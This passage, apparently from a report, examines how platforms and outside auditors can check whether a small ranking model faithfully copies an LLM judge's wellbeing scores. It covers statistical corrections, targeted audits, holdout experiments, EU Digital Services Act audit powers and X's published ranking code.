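L/(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. At r = 0.8, 1,000 human labels do the work of about 2,800, and at r = 0.3 they do the work of 1,100. Z can also be a reader's own report of how a post affected them, but if judges track wellbeing as weakly as the Hong Kong study suggests, the method won't save many surveys.

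Platforms can also misuse prediction-powered inference. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the predictions must be independent of the data used for the correction. If a team improved the judge's instructions on the same 1,000 labels it used for the correction, the judge would look more accurate on them than it is, and the correction would be too small. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adds that teams will collect too few human labels if they plan as if model labels were just as good.

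*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) shows how to use the model to choose which items people label, instead of using a simple random sample, while keeping the resulting confidence intervals valid. This helps with rare harms only if the model can predict roughly where they occur. Otherwise, 1,000 human labels will usually include no example of a harm that appears in one impression in 10,000, so the labels can't be used to correct the judge's errors on it.

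### Checks that an average misses

Ranking favours posts that the student overrates, so auditors should sample the first few positions in the feed separately and compare the two models' scores there. If the student scores posts 0.1 higher than the judge on average at the top of the feed and no higher elsewhere, a full-feed average will hide most of the problem. The judge should score the sampled posts afresh, because reusing scores from the student's training data would make the match look better than it is.

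The weighted formula works for any group of readers, as long as the sample includes enough of that group's impressions. Bounding the miss rate at 1 in 1,000 for each of 50 groups takes 150,000 checks by the judge, which cost $15. With 50 tests at the 95% level, two or three groups will look bad by chance, so auditors should check a second sample before anyone retrains the model. Groups of posts need separate checks too. Xu and colleagues note that the same score from a cheap model can mean different things in different subjects. For instance, it can correspond to a different share of AI-generated images in art than in home decor.

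**Pairs that differ in one fact.** Auditors can give both models the same dieting post with two reader histories, identical except that one mentions an eating disorder. The ratio

change in the student's score / change in the judge's score

should be close to 1. If the judge's score falls by 5.4 and the student's does not move, the ratio is 0. They should also test changes that ought to make no difference, such as rewriting a friendly post in another dialect, where neither score should move. A few hundred pairs can show that the student ignores something important, but since the auditors wrote the pairs, the results don't show how often such cases occur in a real feed.

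People should review a random sample of the cases where the student and judge disagree, without knowing which model gave which score. If they side with the student half the time, many of the student's apparent errors are the judge's. The reviewers also need some cases where the models agree, because otherwise they will miss errors that both models make.

A platform can repeat the audit whenever it changes the judge model or its instructions. Dobi and colleagues compared several language models with a single human reviewer on the same expert-labelled posts. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 percentage points more of the violations than the reviewer, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 points fewer. A platform that switched from Gemini to Claude could therefore measure less harm even if its posts had not changed. If it also retrained its student model on Claude's labels, the student would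 match the new judge and the fidelity figures would hardly change.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes two regular tests of labeling quality. In one, the same model relabels the same old posts under the same prompt, so any change in quality points to a technical fault. The other uses newly added posts to show whether the model is falling behind as content changes. When the policy changes, experts relabel the old posts to show which verdicts the new policy reverses. In a distilled system, those posts show where the student model is out of date.

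The test set itself can miss some kinds of posts, so Pinterest sorts images into 256 broad visual clusters and checks how many the set covers. It then looks for posts unlike those already in the set and sends them to the experts first.

### Why the judge cannot audit itself

A fidelity audit treats the judge's score as the right answer. If the judge and the ranking model both call a harmful post harmless, yᵢ is 0 and the audit counts this as a success. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their comparisons.

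Asking a second language model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the judge. Human raters can tell whether the judge followed its instructions, but both they and the judge are guessing about the effect on readers, who know most about it themselves.

A platform can pick impressions at random and ask the readers, perhaps the next day, whether they are glad they saw the post. This measures their satisfaction on reflection with particular posts, and it can show that the judge overrates some kind of content. However, people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't, and a reader relapsing into an eating disorder may be glad to have seen a post about fasting.

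Measuring longer-term effects requires an experiment. The platform could randomly assign people to feeds that use the judge's scores, the student's scores or no wellbeing term, and are otherwise identical. Comparing the judge's group with the group that has no wellbeing term would show whether the judge's scores improve wellbeing, and comparing it with the student's group would show how much of that effect is lost in distillation. If the platform keeps the group with no wellbeing term for months as a *holdout*, it can also see whether effects build up.

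The obstacle is sample size, because each group needs about 16/d² people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the 5% level. For an effect of 0.03, about as large as the improvement in polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, that is about 18,000 people per group. If each person requests the feed ten times a day and the judge scores 500 candidates each time, judging costs 50 cents per person per day at the invented price. Two months of the judge's feed for one group would then cost $540,000, which a large platform can easily pay.

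But if the student loses a tenth of that effect, the difference to detect is only 0.003. Each group then needs 1.8 million people, and the judge's feed costs $54 million. Wellbeing experiments can therefore test whether the judge's feed improves wellbeing, but they will rarely show how much of the improvement the student loses. To estimate that loss, platforms have to compare the student's scores with the judge's, which is useful only if an experiment has shown that the judge's scores are worth copying.

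Holdouts can also understate the harm a student model causes once creators adapt to its rankings. People in the holdout still see posts by creators who write for the main feed, so if the rankings have led those creators into bad habits, both groups are harmed and the difference between them shrinks.

### Who can check

So far the platform has audited itself. It has the data, but it also has reasons to want a good result. The EU's Digital Services Act gives others some power to examine platforms, and *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) summarises much of the relevant law. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the serious risks that their services create, including risks to public health, risks to minors, and serious harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing. The Act names the design of the recommender as a factor in those risks.

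Article 37 requires these platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors check whether the platform has met its duties under the Act, which don't include testing whether a small model agrees with a large one. A platform could probably pass without comparing its student with the judge, unless the auditors decided that a proper risk assessment needed the comparison. Bekavac and Mayer cite a warning that, without concrete methods, such audits could turn into "audit-washing".

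The Act also lets regulators demand an explanation of how a recommender works. Vetted researchers can request non-public data to study these risks, under detailed rules that have applied since October 2025. The Act neither mentions source code nor excludes it from these requests. For a wellbeing student model, the most useful request would be for a random sample of impressions with their selection probabilities and both models' scores, along with the judge's instructions and the weight on the wellbeing term. Outsiders could then repeat most of the tests above.

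Auditors may struggle to get the data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the Act, one of which concerned researchers' access to data. Regulators have also started to act on feed design. In November 2026 the EU told TikTok to change its For You feed (Euronews, *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'*, 2026). A regulator can do this on evidence of harm alone, without knowing whether the judge, the student or the ranking formula caused it.

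X has published code, which goes further than the Act requires. Bekavac and Mayer studied the September 2025 release, about 615,000 lines, by tracing each decision in the finished timeline back to the models and data behind it. In 13 places, the live code depended on something X had not released. For example, all 30 ranking weights had a default of zero, with the real values set elsewhere. The code also used labels from Grok such as "spam" and "low quality" but did not include the prompts or define the terms. Another 36 references to missing settings were in code the feed no longer used, and a careless reader could have reported these as settings X was withholding.

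In January 2026 X replaced that code with a rewritten version, which heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* criticised for leaving out the weights. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that on August 13 X added the working weights and the code that filters posts. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* also notes that the release includes the filter for problematic content. The 2025 code would not have allowed the earlier comparison of replies with likes.

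They still can't work out a post's score for a particular person, because the weights apply to predictions that depend on that person's private history. The ranking formula also doesn't show what the model has learned. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann argues that a model trained on engagement can come to favour angry posts even if nothing in the code tells it to. A student model trained on wellbeing judgments could likewise have learned to give lower scores to posts written in a certain dialect. The code would show where the student's score enters the formula and how much weight it gets, but not that the score was wrong.

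Published code may also differ from the code that runs. In July 2026 Elon Musk promised that outside reviewers would check whether X's running system matches its public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, notes that X's earlier offers of transparency fell short. Such a review would reveal much about the formula, but a language-model judge is harder to verify because the same model may give a different answer when an auditor runs it again. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that auditors will also need the stored outputs.

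Platforms have some fair reasons for withholding information. Publishing full details of a safety filter would help people evade it, and reader histories are private. Giving vetted researchers supervised access addresses much of this, but not all, and it excludes journalists and most of the public. Outsiders can also collect feeds from volunteers and score them with their own judge. This would show whether the top posts appear to benefit the people who see them, but not which part of the system is at fault if they don't.

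### What each test can find

| Test | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Judge rescores random impressions | Average loss on what people see | Rare harms; posts the feed never showed |
| Judge rescores risky impressions, weighted back | Known kinds of rare harm | Harms that the risk score does not recognise |
| Judge rescores rejected candidates | Good posts that the student scored too low | Anything outside the pool sampled |
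| Separate sample from the top of the feed | Posts that the student overrates | Good posts further down |
| Results for each group | Damage concentrated in one group | Groups that nobody listed |
| Pairs that differ in one fact | Context that the student ignores | How often such cases occur |
| People review disagreements | Which of the two models is wrong | Errors that both models make |
| Old test set after every change | Technical faults; shifts in the judge's standards | New kinds of content |
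| Reader surveys | Posts that the judge overrates or underrates | Slow effects; people who do not answer |
| Randomized holdout | Whether the wellbeing term helps people | Small losses from distillation; effects on creators |
| Reading published code | Weights, filters and missing parts | What the models have learned; whether the code runs |
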